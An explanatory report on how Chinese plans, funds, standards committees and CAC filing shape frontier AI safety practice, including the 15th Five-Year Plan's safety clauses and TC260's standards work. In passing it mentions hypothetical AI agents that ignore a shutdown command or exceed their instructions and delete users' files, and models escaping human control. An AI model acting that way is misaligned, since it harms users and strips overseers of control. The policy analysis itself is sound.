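# How Chinese state planning instruments shape frontier AI safety practice

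## What are China's planning instruments, and what does "AI safety" mean there?

The Chinese state directs industries through tools called planning instruments. For artificial intelligence (AI), it uses three that predate the AI boom: national plans that set priorities, funds that invest public money, and committees that write technical standards. These now reach the companies that build China's most capable models, alongside a newer licensing system for public AI services. The state uses these instruments both to push the companies to build and spread AI and to set much of what it asks of them on safety: how they test models, what the models may say, and how they manage risk.

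### Who runs the plans, the funds and the standards

A Five-Year Plan sets economic and social priorities for ministries and local governments. China has carried out 14 since 1953, and the 15th covers 2026 to 2030. On 12 March 2026 the national legislature, the National People's Congress, approved the new plan and adopted a law on how such plans are made. According to Xinhua's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026), the Communist Party's Central Committee makes recommendations, the State Council (China's cabinet) turns them into a draft, and the Congress reviews and approves it. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the state's economic planning body, does the detailed drafting with other ministries.

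The full text of the law, which Hubei Daily (2026) printed, makes clear whom a plan binds. Article 26 tells ministries and local governments to make policies that fit the plan. Article 27 sends central government money first to the plan's major tasks and projects. Under Article 34, progress on the plan becomes an important reference for judging how well each region and department has done its job. These duties all fall on officials. The law gives companies none, although it does describe the plan as a document that should "guide and regulate" the conduct of actors across society. (Xinhua's English summary keeps only "guide".)

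That fits the longer shift from directives to guidelines described in *Plenums and Plans in China* (Harris, 2026). Guidelines can fail to achieve their aims. In the official explanations of the law, collected with *关于《中华人民共和国国家发展规划法（草案）》的说明* (Li, 2026), Zheng Shanjie, who heads the NDRC, admits that the plans' targets and the government's policy tools have not always matched.

A state guidance fund is a pool of public money that a government sets up to draw private capital into industries it favours. It buys stakes in companies, often through other funds. The NDRC and the Ministry of Finance set up the national one, the National Venture Capital Guidance Fund. The 15th Five-Year Plan, in EUCLERA's English translation, lists it among the sources of long-term money for technology companies. Provinces and cities run their own funds. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues,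 2026), written after the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, describes central and local governments as seeking equity in start-ups. Companies that plan to expand abroad often resist, because a state shareholder can be a liability there.

The Standardization Administration of China oversees the national standards committees, which write the technical specifications that products and services should meet. The cybersecurity committee, TC260, writes most Chinese AI safety standards. It works under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the main regulator of online content and public AI services.

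The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) promotes and regulates the technology industry. It oversees the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute that tests models and drafts industry commitments. The Ministry of Science and Technology funds research, and the Ministry of Public Security polices networks and cybercrime.

These agencies answer to different people. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, the CAC sits under a Party commission on cyberspace, and Zhuang Rongwen, its head since 2018, is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. The NDRC is in the portfolio of Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who oversees economic planning and technology. Developers hear from both the CAC, which clears chatbots for public use as part of the Party's system for managing information,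 and the NDRC, which drafts the plans as part of the Party's system for managing growth.

### How much legal force each document has

Chinese AI policy documents vary widely in force, but foreign commentators often treat them all as regulations. The table ranks them from strongest to weakest by their practical effect on a company.

| Type of document | Issuer | Force for a company | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
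| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding | Cybersecurity Law, with an article on AI since January 2026 |
| Ministry rule | CAC, usually with other ministries | Binding | Interim Measures for generative AI services, 2023 |
| Mandatory standard (label GB) | Standards administration | Binding | Labelling of AI-generated content, in force since September 2025 |
| Recommended standard (label GB/T) | Standards administration | Voluntary on paper | Basic security requirements for generative AI services, in force since November 2025 |
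| Technical document | TC260 | None | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, September 2026 |
| Plan language | Party, State Council and Congress | None directly; it binds officials | The 15th Five-Year Plan's call for risk management over an AI system's whole life |

The Five-Year Plan, in the bottom row, is approved by the country's highest legislature but contains no rules that a company could break. Its effect depends on whether lower-level officials turn a sentence about AI risk into a rule, a budget line or a standard.

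The distinction between "voluntary" and "binding" is also less clear in practice. A recommended standard becomes hard to refuse once a regulator uses it to assess licence applications, as has happened with the security requirements for generative AI. Documents can also become more binding over time. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) compare TC260's framework to the voluntary AI risk guidance of the US standards institute NIST, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards and rules much faster.

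### One word for safety and security

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In English-language writing on AI, "safety" mostly means that a system does no accidental harm, while "security" means protection from attack or, in politics, from threats to the state. Translators have to choose between the two, and they don't always choose the same one. The cover of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) uses *anquan* in both the title and the committee's name, but the English beneath has "Safety" in the title and "Cybersecurity" in the committee's name.

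Of the two meanings of "AI safety", political security fairly clearly comes first in the rules that bind companies today. According to the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and information policy, the recommended standard on generative AI lists 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values", a category that includes threats to national unity and social stability. One of the bodies behind the standard also helped write sample test questions that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power.

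In 2025, the group then asked three Chinese models for exchange programmes on preserving Uyghur culture, a request that looks harmless. Models from DeepSeek and Zhipu named no programmes and praised government policy. Alibaba's model named some but also recommended state-sponsored initiatives. Three answers to one question are too few to show how often this happens, but they do show what kind of output a Chinese developer may have to count as "unsafe".

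The same word also covers machines that escape human control. TC260's framework includes both meanings. Sheehan and Singer found nearly thirty risks in its 2025 version, from prohibited content to weapons and runaway systems. This is partly because a cybersecurity committee under a content regulator wrote the list, but the two concerns are also related. Sheehan and Singer interpret the Party's worry about runaway AI as a worry that AI could escape human control, "and therefore the party's". On that reading, a chatbot that questions the Party's account of Taiwan and an AI agent that ignores a shutdown command are the same kind of failure, because both systems have escaped the Party's control.

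This is an outside interpretation, and grouping these concerns under one heading does not mean they get equal attention. Sheehan and Singer themselves name politically sensitive content as the core driver of China's binding AI rules so far. In July 2026, contacts close to the regulators similarly told Graylin and colleagues that safety means security and control of information. Paul Triolo, another contributor to that report, attended the same conference and was struck by how far the discussion had moved. He agrees that *anquan* has usually meant public safety and social stability, but sees loss of control and AI-assisted attacks starting to enter its everyday meaning. The two accounts are compatible if the regulators' working definition lags behind what safety researchers and senior leaders now discuss.

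### Frontier risks

Frontier risks are severe risks from the most capable AI models: help with biological, chemical or cyber attacks, and loss of human control over the system. The term leaves out most of what *anquan* covers, including political speech, fraud, privacy breaches and faulty medical advice. These can all do harm, but they do not require a cutting-edge model.

TC260's framework is the closest thing to an official Chinese list of frontier risks. The 2025 version warned that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. The preface to the 2026 version singles out cyberattacks that AI makes more automated and larger in scale, and models that have begun to improve themselves. It also raises the question of whether the speed and direction of AI development could exceed human foresight and control. However, the framework's chapter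 on principles opens by calling the promotion of AI innovation the top priority, and the framework is a technical document that does not oblige companies to act.

Asia Society found that no Chinese body both specialises in evaluating the risks of frontier models and holds authority over the fields they affect. Several institutes can test models but cannot stop a release. The CAC can stop the release of services offered to the public, but its expertise is in content and data. Asia Society describes a similar gap in the US government, whose best model testers also lack regulatory authority.

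### The main developers

Six companies account for most of China's frontier models. They differ in ownership and in whether they publish open weights, model parameters that anyone can download, run and modify.

DeepSeek's ownership has changed the most. Liang Wenfeng launched the company in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and its V3 and R1 models made it famous worldwide in early 2025. It took no outside investment until June 2026, when it raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7.4 billion). The Business Times' *China's DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026) reported that investors had to invest through a partnership that Liang manages, which kept him in control. A second round followed in October. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that the investors included powerful state-backed institutions, while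 Griessel's *Who Owns DeepSeek, The Chinese AI Company?* (2026) puts the round at $15 billion and names the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL as investors. Graylin and colleagues had already called DeepSeek partly state-owned in July. The company publishes its models' weights and intends to continue.

Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, is listed in New York and Hong Kong. It develops the Qwen models and publishes the weights of many but keeps others closed. Chinese lab leaders described that choice to Graylin as a business decision.

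Zhipu, which uses the name Z.ai abroad, grew out of Tsinghua University and listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Its GLM-5.2 model has open weights, and the company has trained a version of it on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. Moonshot, a private start-up in Beijing, released its flagship model, Kimi K3, shortly before the Shanghai conference in July 2026, and the release set off a debate in the United States about Chinese open-weight models.

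MiniMax, based in Shanghai, also listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and publishes the weights of its M-series language models. ByteDance, the private company that created TikTok, has published some smaller models but, unlike the other developers, keeps the leading models behind its chatbot Doubao closed. It offers them through its own apps and cloud service.

### Four ways to change what a company does

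Based on conversations around one conference, Graylin says that Chinese frontier labs generally treat safety as a compliance obligation and not as a research priority of their own. If so, the state's instruments should explain much of what the labs do. But a lab can also run a safety test because customers ask for it, because its reputation abroad depends on it, or because its researchers think it matters. An instrument could influence a lab by four routes, and asking which one applies helps separate the state's influence from these other motives.

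- It can *require* something: a mandatory standard obliges AI services to label the content they generate.
- It can *gate* entry to the market: a company must complete a procedure with the CAC known as filing, which includes a security assessment, before it offers a generative AI service to the Chinese public.
- It can *pay*: state-backed institutions put money into DeepSeek in October 2026, whether or not they asked for anything on safety in return.
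- It can *signal* what the state will require later: TC260 published its first framework in September 2024, drafted a list of standards to implement it four months afterwards, and by October 2025 had some of them, on labelling, in force.

Signals leave the least evidence of their influence, because a company that responds to one acts before any rule exists, which from outside looks much like acting on its own judgement.

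## What do the national plans ask for on AI safety, and how do they reach companies?

China's national plans have called for safe AI since 2017, and the newest one does so in the most detail. The plans set numerical targets for AI adoption and the size of the industry, but not for safety. This matters because officials carry out the plans, and they have the strongest reason to act on goals their superiors can measure.

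### The 2017 plan and AI Plus

Under the State Council's New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017, China was to keep up with the leading countries in AI by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The core AI industry was to exceed 1 trillion yuan by 2030, and related industries 10 trillion. The plan also set safety goals for 2025. By then, China was to have the beginnings of a system of AI laws and ethical norms, and the ability to assess and control AI's safety risks. The plan included no measure for these goals, so people can reasonably disagree about whether China met the deadline. By 2025, ministries had issued several binding rules, but the legislature had passed no AI law.

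AI Plus followed in August 2025. Its founding document, the State Council's *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025), addresses provincial governments and ministries, not companies. It directs them to spread AI through six areas: science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and global cooperation. "Safe and controllable" is one of its guiding principles. Its best-known targets are for uptake of "new-generation smart terminals, AI agents and other applications" to pass 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

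Foreign coverage often overstates the target. The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026) describes it as integrating AI into 90% of China's economy. The actual target is narrower and vaguer. Terminals are devices, and the 15th Five-Year Plan, in EUCLERA's translation, gives AI-enabled smartphones, computers and intelligent robots as examples. The sentence that sets the target does not specify whether the percentage refers to people, households or companies. China could get a long way towards 90% as people replace old phones with new ones that have a built-in assistant. That would reward a developer such as Alibaba or ByteDance for reaching many users, which would not require a frontier model.

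### The safety clauses of the 15th Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which the National People's Congress approved in March 2026, mentions AI far more often than the 14th, from 2021. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of short comments by specialists in Chinese technology policy, the economist Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions, against six in the 2021 plan. *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, counts 30, presumably by a stricter method. The new plan also covers AI safety in more detail than the 14th, which briefly mentioned innovation in AI safety technology. Concordia says that AI safety has entered a Five-Year Plan for the first time, though its own text notes the earlier mention.

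Most of that detail is in chapter 14, on regulation, which promises to strengthen "algorithm registration, transparency management, and security assessment". Companies already go through registration and assessment with the CAC. The chapter also calls for a "full-lifecycle AI risk management system", covering a model from development through to use, and a framework of "security monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response". It proposes to explore rules for dividing rights and liabilities among developers, operators and users.

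A few other lines in the plan bear on safety. Its list of scientific priorities includes research on interpretability, which studies how a model arrives at its outputs. The plan calls for government offices to adopt large language models in a "safe, prudent, and orderly manner". It also calls for a comprehensive system for evaluating models, but that passage is about what models can do and does not mention dangerous capabilities.

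Concordia AI points out that chapter 14 names only three concrete harms: data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches. None of them is a frontier risk. Concordia considers general wording sensible in a document that has to last five years. This is fair, because a ministry can later add biological or cyber risks without contradicting the plan. However, the same wording also lets a ministry interpret "risk" as whatever it already regulated.

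The plan's most discussed phrase concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work. EUCLERA translates the phrase as "actively exploring pathways towards general AI". It appears in a passage on model algorithms, next to AI agents and robots, with no timetable or safety condition. According to Concordia AI, the term had not appeared in a major national document since a brief mention at a Politburo meeting in 2023, and the Chinese wording does not necessarily carry the connotations that "AGI" has in English. Johanna Costigan, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thinks officials deliberately say little about AGI and have steered companies towards present-day AI and away from debates about when AGI will come.

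The plan's chapter on emerging industries also endorses "trigger-based regulation". The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang explains in the DigiChina forum that this means regulators let a technology go ahead and step in quickly once concrete risks emerge, and she says China has taken a similar stance on generative AI. This can work for fraud and deepfakes, where the early cases are visible and usually small, but it suits frontier risks badly because the first clear case might be the catastrophe. Much of the protection against frontier risks therefore depends on whether anyone builds the early-warning system that chapter 14 promises.

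### Which goals have numbers

The table at the front of the plan has 20 indicators for 2030. None measures AI safety, and none measures AI directly. The nearest is the share of GDP from the core industries of the digital economy, which should rise from 10.5% to 12.5%. The table's "Security and Safeguards" category covers only grain and energy production. The National Development and Reform Commission's annual review, *Report on the Implementation of the 2025 Plan* (2026), similarly lists food, energy, resources and supply chains in its summary of the year's progress on security.

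The largest AI figure, a projection that the output of AI-related industries would exceed 10 trillion yuan by 2030, is not in the plan's table. Zheng Shanjie, the head of the NDRC, cited it at a press conference in March 2026, Concordia AI reports. The 2017 plan had used the same figure for the same year. Zheng's figure is a forecast, and officials' assessments do not depend on whether it proves correct.

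One harm from AI, job loss, does affect an indicator. The plan aims to keep urban unemployment below 5.5%, so an official who ignores jobs lost to AI may miss a figure that Beijing watches. AI policy has also become more concrete on employment. The plan calls for retraining and for monitoring AI's effects on the labour market, and Concordia AI notes that the government is preparing a separate policy document on AI and jobs. No comparable statistic would worsen as frontier risks grew.

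### How a target travels to a city

The plan's closing chapters describe how it will be carried out. Provinces must submit their own development plans to the NDRC, which checks that they fit the national one. Annual plans break the main indicators into yearly steps. Every region and ministry reports on its progress to the Party's Central Committee, and the government evaluates the whole plan halfway through and at the end. In line with the new planning law, superiors take the results into account when they judge a region or department.

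Eight of the plan's 20 indicators are binding, including forest cover, air quality and grain. Under the plan, the government will divide up and assign responsibility for these. The other 12, including every economic indicator, are "anticipatory". For industrial goals of this kind, officials are supposed to create favourable conditions and leave the rest to the market. But the plan puts tasks related to "security safeguards" in the stricter group, along with public services and the environment. An official could argue that AI safety belongs there, but the plan leaves this unclear.

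Chongqing, a city of more than 30 million people that ranks as a province, shows how national targets carry over into local plans. On 31 July 2026, the Chongqing Municipal People's Government published its AI plan for 2026 to 2030, *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026). The plan copies the AI Plus target exactly, with uptake of terminals and agents above 90% by 2030, and adds a local figure of more than 250 billion yuan for the core industry. In the same sentence as the local figure, it sets the goal of a "basically" sound system of safety governance and regulation by then. The city's districts and departments can check each year how far they are from 250 billion yuan, but they have no such test for whether the safety system is "basically" sound.

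| Document | Goal with a number | Safety goal | What pins the safety goal down |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI plan, 2017 | Core industry above 1 trillion yuan by 2030 | Early system of laws; ability to assess and control risks | A deadline, 2025 |
| AI Plus, 2025 | Uptake of terminals and agents above 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030 | "Safe and controllable" as a guiding principle | Nothing |
| 15th Five-Year Plan, 2026 | Core digital industries at 12.5% of GDP by 2030 | Lifecycle risk management; monitoring, early warning and emergency response | Only the end of the plan, 2030 |
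| Chongqing AI plan, 2026 | Uptake above 90% and core industry above 250 billion yuan by 2030 | Safety governance "basically" sound | A deadline, 2030 |

None of these safety goals has a number, and none of the clauses names a body that must answer for it.

Companies never receive uptake targets directly. The targets reach them through city governments that want to buy their models, host their data centres or find uses for their agents. Such offers can include state funds. Some ethics work also reaches companies through cities. Xinhua's *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026) reports that Xin Guobin, a vice minister at MIIT, said in August 2026 that several cities were being organised to pilot AI ethics reviews and related services. Xinhua mentions no numerical target for the cities.

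### Following one clause down

The clause on monitoring, early warning and emergency response is worth tracing because no older rule covers it and it could apply to frontier risks. It has moved through the system in these steps.

1. In April 2025 Xi Jinping spoke about AI at a Politburo study session. Concordia AI finds that the plan's wording closely mirrors Xi's remarks.
2. In March 2026 the Five-Year Plan adopted the language.
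3. That same month, the NDRC's annual report called for faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks. A year earlier, Concordia AI notes, the report had only a brief phrase about integrating safety and ethics into research and applications.
4. In May the State Council put better AI governance and faster work on comprehensive AI legislation on its agenda for the year, as MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026) reports.
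5. In August MIIT announced that China had formulated nearly 200 key AI standards. The figure covers AI in general, and Xinhua does not break out how many concern safety.
6. In November the NDRC promised safety standards that cover the whole life of an AI system.

None of these documents obliges a developer to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, warn anyone or have an emergency plan. TC260's framework offers guidance on these matters, but companies don't have to follow it. A developer that wanted to comply with the clause today would have to decide for itself which models to monitor, what counts as an emergency and whom to contact.

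Miao Wei, a former MIIT minister who now sits on China's political advisory body, has made a more specific proposal. In a People's Daily article summarised by Concordia AI, he calls for several ministries to set up a joint system for AI emergencies and hold regular drills. This would make those ministries responsible for carrying out the clause, but so far it is only his suggestion.

The clauses on registration and security assessment do name real duties for companies, but the CAC was enforcing those duties years before the 2026 plan, and companies were already doing the compliance work. These clauses confirm the regulator's existing practice and make it less likely that a later reform will drop it.

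The plan's cybersecurity section may reach developers sooner. Mei Danowski, a cybersecurity analyst writing in the DigiChina forum, finds its requirements more detailed than the previous plan's, with product standards and new security assessments for cloud services. Alibaba and ByteDance both sell access to their models through their own clouds.

### The November announcement and the missing AI law

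A comprehensive AI law would be the most direct way to turn plan language into company duties. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng, deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high technology, said that China would speed up work on one. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) describes a two-part programme, with a basic law to support the rest of the legal system for AI and a set of narrower laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses, along with safety standards and ethical norms for an AI system's whole life. Caixin adds that China still has no national law devoted to AI.

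According to Sina Finance's report of the briefing (2026), Wang said that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world that year and that a Chinese model had helped to deal with an international emergency, which Wang did not name. Wang concluded that no company or country can handle AI safety alone, and called for shared safety standards and for countries to alert each other to vulnerabilities. According to Yicai's report (2026), Wang also listed domestic harms, which were job losses, algorithmic discrimination, deepfakes, leaks of private data and emotional dependence on chatbots.

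The November remarks were less new than the headlines suggested. The State Council's agenda in May had already paired a comprehensive law with narrower ones on data, computing power, algorithms and major uses. TMTPost's *发改委：将加快人工智能法的立法进程* (2026) reports that the NDRC's spokesman, Jiang Yi, promised at another briefing on 31 July to speed up the AI law so that AI could develop both quickly and steadily. The November remarks added the promise of lifecycle safety standards, but in the published accounts Wang gave no date for either the law or the standards.

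The legislature has been more cautious than the ministries. The NPC Standing Committee's *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) lists 15 bills for further review and 19 for a first reading, none of them on AI. It puts "healthy development of AI" in a third group, preparatory projects, in the same phrase as online abuse. The relevant bodies are to research and draft these projects, and the committee will review them "as circumstances allow". Changhao's *Updates on NPC Delegates' 2025 Legislative Proposals* found no meaningful news of the AI law in the legislature's committee reports on delegates' bills.

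So a law is unlikely before late 2027. A major bill usually needs several readings, months apart. NPC Observer's *Year in Review* recounts that the Standing Committee reviewed the planning law three times before it went to the full Congress. The next sign of progress will be the 2027 legislative plan. If AI moves up to the list of first readings, the promises made in November will have begun to create obligations.

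Even then, safety may not be the law's main purpose. In May, the vice minister of justice Wu Zeng listed the AI law under promoting scientific and technological innovation when he described the government's legislative work, according to Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法* (2026). In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), two prominent legal scholars, Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin, favour targeted rules first and a comprehensive law once conditions are ready. But they suggest moving registration and security assessment into higher-level law over the next three to five years, which would make both harder to evade.

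For now the legislature prefers to add AI provisions to existing laws. In October 2025 it amended the Cybersecurity Law to include an article on AI, which took effect in January 2026. The article commits the state to support AI research, computing power and training data, improve ethical norms, and strengthen risk monitoring and safety supervision. Regulators can cite the article as grounds for new rules, but developers cannot violate it because it places obligations only on the state.

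### Do adoption targets crowd out safety?

If officials are promoted for meeting numerical targets, and adoption has such targets but safety doesn't, then adoption should take money and attention that safety needs. China's data centres show how this can happen. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China writes in the DigiChina forum that local governments rushed to build them to meet regional targets, often without regard to power supply or demand. Beijing is still trying to curb this. Now Finance's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reports that at the July briefing Jiang warned local governments not to rush into a national computing network that may attract 4 trillion yuan of new investment by 2030.

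The counterargument is that a state that puts AI into hospitals, factories and government offices has to deal with the failures, so it has a strong reason to want models that are reliable and under control. Senior officials do call for both adoption and control. The government's 2026 work report pushed for faster use of AI agents and large-scale commercial application, according to Xinhua's *China to create new forms of smart economy* (2026), and it was also the first such report to call for better AI governance. Premier Li Qiang also called for both at a State Council study session, according to Gov.cn, after a briefing by the head of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. MIIT's minister, Li Lecheng, told reporters in March that AI must remain under human control.

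The timing of rules is better evidence than speeches, which are easy to make. Two national standards, on labelling AI-generated content and on the security of generative AI services, came into force within three months of AI Plus. Regulators had drafted both before the adoption drive began, so they are limited evidence. But they count against the strongest version of the crowding-out claim, that the push for adoption halts regulation.

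The weaker claim that deployment encourages some kinds of safety work is harder to dismiss, because customers demand fixes for the failures they notice. A hospital will notice if a model gives wrong advice, goes down or leaks records, but not if it could help someone make a pathogen, since that ability does not interfere with the hospital's work. Customers will also notice if an agent exceeds its instructions and deletes their files, so mass use of agents could push companies to work on everyday forms of loss of control. Customer pressure is much less likely to produce tests for biological or cyber misuse.

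The lack of a numerical safety target may matter less than it seems. Plans can be poor guides to outcomes. Jeremy Wallace, who studies Chinese politics, notes in the DigiChina forum that China's growth in solar power far exceeded the previous plan. A crude safety target, such as a quota of tested models, might also produce little but paperwork. The adoption targets do not push companies towards the most dangerous systems, since cheap models in phones count towards them as much as frontier models do. Chen (2026), in *Why Beijing Is Playing It Safe With AI*, finds the plan's tone on AI "remarkably subdued" given how well Chinese developers are doing.

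The adoption targets probably do little harm to content controls and ordinary reliability, which regulators and customers demand. The targets are more likely to harm work on frontier risks. If Graylin is right that Chinese labs treat safety mostly as compliance, risks that neither officials' targets nor companies' legal duties cover will get attention only from people who already care about them.

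## Who writes the safety standards, and when does a voluntary standard bind?

The NDRC has promised safety standards for an AI system's whole life cycle, but committees will write them. Three committees could do this: the cybersecurity committee TC260, a general AI subcommittee called SC42, and MIIT's own committee, set up in late 2024. AI companies take part in all three. Most of what the committees publish is voluntary, but companies end up having to follow some of it to do business.

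### Three committees and two institutes

Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC, chairs TC260, as SESEC's *Agenda of SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) shows. SESEC is a partly EU-funded project that follows Chinese standards for European industry. Its *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) puts the number of national standards TC260 has published on cybersecurity and data security at more than 400.

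TC260 used to cover AI in the same working group as quantum computing and other new technologies. On 20 March 2026 it announced a separate AI group, WG9. By April WG9 had 89 member organisations, including the Chinese arms of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Siemens. Its leaders all come from state-backed bodies. The chair, Zhou Bowen, directs the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, lists four vice-chairs, from CAICT, the national cyber-emergency centre (CNCERT), a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security and a state centre that evaluates IT security.

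SC42 is the Chinese counterpart of the international AI standards subcommittee with the same number, and it covers everything from chips to robots. It has 602 member companies and 27 working groups, including one on trustworthy AI, according to SESEC's *Report on SAC/SC42 Plenary Meeting 2025* (2025). SC42 belongs to a larger committee on information technology, TC28. SESEC's *Composition Plan of the 5th National Technical Committee on Information Technology Standardization* (2026) lists MIIT officials as TC28's chair and three of its five vice-chairs.

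MIIT's own committee writes industry standards, not national ones. It began with 41 members, including executives from Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and Huawei, according to TechNode's *China’s Ministry of Industry and Information Technology establishes AI standardization technical committee* (2024). A year later it had more than 800 member organisations, and 88 draft standards had passed its working groups, as SESEC's *MIIT/TC01 AI Convened Second Plenary Meeting of 2025* reports.

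| Committee | Chair | Secretariat | Companies that take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| TC260 | Wang Jingtao, CAC (for WG9, Zhou Bowen) | CESI | Alibaba Cloud, ByteDance's cloud arm and Huawei as drafters; Microsoft in WG9 |
| SC42, under TC28 | Xiong Jijun, MIIT (for TC28) | CESI | On TC28: Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, SenseTime, Microsoft |
| MIIT's AI committee | Zheng Zhiming, Chinese Academy of Sciences | CAICT | Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Huawei, SenseTime |

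CESI in the table is the China Electronics Standardization Institute, which runs two of the three secretariats.

The committees' remits overlap. The founding plan of MIIT's committee covers the identification and prevention of AI risks, safety governance, ethics and data security, and TC260 works on most of these too. SC42 has a project on evaluating a language model's alignment, roughly whether the model does what people intend. SESEC sees potential for competition between MIIT's committee and SC42. Since MIIT officials also lead SC42's parent, this competition may be more between the two institutes that run the secretariats, CESI and CAICT, than between ministries.

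The rival bodies also share members. Wei Kai of CAICT is both secretary-general of MIIT's committee and a vice-chair of WG9, and You Fang of Huawei sits on MIIT's committee and on TC28. On safety, though, TC260 has a clear advantage because its chair helps run the agency that decides which chatbots may be released to the public. That makes TC260's standards riskier for companies to ignore than the other bodies' standards.

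### How a standard gets made

In early 2026 the CAC proposed a mandatory standard on the security of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks by using other software.

WG9 took up the proposal at its first meeting, which began on 31 March. SESEC reports that some participants thought the definition of an agent was unclear and the technology immature, and worried that binding rules would come too early and hold back innovation.

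The proposal then received project approval, which made it an official assignment. The Standardization Administration of China's *关于下达《智能体应用安全基本要求》等29项强制性国家标准计划和相关标准外文版计划的通知* (2026), dated 27 June, lists the agent standard first among 29 mandatory projects, which also include standards for heated tobacco and hedge trimmers. The notice makes the CAC responsible for the standard and assigns the work to TC260. The state-owned telecoms operator China Mobile leads the drafting, with CESI and CNCERT. They have 18 months, so the standard is due by the end of 2027.

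The drafters must now write a working draft for WG9 to discuss, then a version for public comment. Technical review comes next, followed by approval and publication. Recommended standards go through similar stages but are introduced in much larger batches. The Standardization Administration's seventh batch for 2026 contains 397 recommended-standard projects, 97 of which revise existing standards.

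Standards can go unrevised for so long that an AI standard would become useless. In the June notice, 24 of the 29 mandatory projects update older standards, one of which dates from 2003.

The recommended standard on generative AI has been through the whole procedure, which took at least 20 months. The China Media Project found that it was in development by February 2024, and it took effect on 1 November 2025. DeepSeek released the models that made the company famous midway through that period.

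For urgent matters, TC260's secretariat can act faster by issuing practice guides, technical documents that do not need to become national standards first. When an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread through China in early 2026, MIIT issued a warning through a vulnerability database on 5 February, and by April TC260 had drafted a guide to using the agent safely.

### What the committee is working on in 2026

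On 4 April, TC260 published its 2026 priorities, which include six AI topics: risk grading for AI applications, assessment of organisations' AI security maturity, AI companions, agents, guardrails, and the protection of data and personal information. WG9 held its second plenary in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May. According to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026), more than 350 people from over 200 organisations attended and discussed 16 proposed national standards.

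Few if any of these projects seem to be about frontier risks. SESEC's agenda for WG9's first meeting, six weeks earlier, lists ten standards in preparation, on topics such as government use of large models, training data, the detection of AI-generated content and the protection of minors. None of the titles mentions biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control. A standard on AI services that write code could touch on cyberattacks, depending on what the drafters include.

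The two standards on agents come closest. The mandatory one is due to cover human intervention in high-risk operations and emergency shutdown, which would help against an agent that exceeds its instructions. May's 16 proposals may have included topics missing from the earlier agenda, but none of TC260's six priorities suggests a standard for testing dangerous capabilities.

The chair does seem to want more. AI Safety in China reports that Zhou called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at the first meeting. WG9's tasks also include proposing an overall system of AI safety standards. In April, TC260 was still using its list from January 2025. If WG9 wants standards on frontier risks, they should first appear in the new list.

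### How a voluntary standard comes to bind

A recommended standard starts to bind when a regulator, a customer or a later rule relies on it.

Filing with the CAC is the clearest example in AI of how a voluntary standard can bind in practice. The China Media Project describes meeting the CAC's standards as part of filing, so a developer that ignores the recommended standard on generative AI risks its access to Chinese consumers.

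A contract could also make a voluntary standard binding, for example if a ministry bought only models that met it. WG9's project on government use of large models would suit this well, but no AI contract of this kind is publicly known.

Regulators can also informally measure a company against a voluntary text. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, describes TC260's framework as a ruler for this purpose in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Wen gives no example of a regulator doing this to an AI developer, and no case is known. One case outside AI is the CAC's November 2025 draft scheme for security labels on internet-connected products, which starts with home cameras and takes its tests from a TC260 practice guide. TC260 members have since proposed turning that guide into a national standard.

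Under the June notice, a mandatory standard on the fitting of orthopaedic braces is to replace a voluntary ("recommended") one from 2024. The agent standard in the same notice would be mandatory from the start, with no earlier voluntary version to replace.

Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, written after the framework's 2025 update, argued that the CAC was in no hurry to issue new binding rules and was keeping its influence through TC260 instead. In 2026 the CAC has been more willing to issue binding rules. On 10 April it and four other agencies issued rules on AI companions, and WG9 is writing a mandatory standard to accompany them. WG9's leaders expect the standard to be approved for publication in April 2027, nine months after the rules took effect. Until then, providers have to follow the rules without a finished technical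 standard, and the drafts are probably their best guide to what the CAC will accept.

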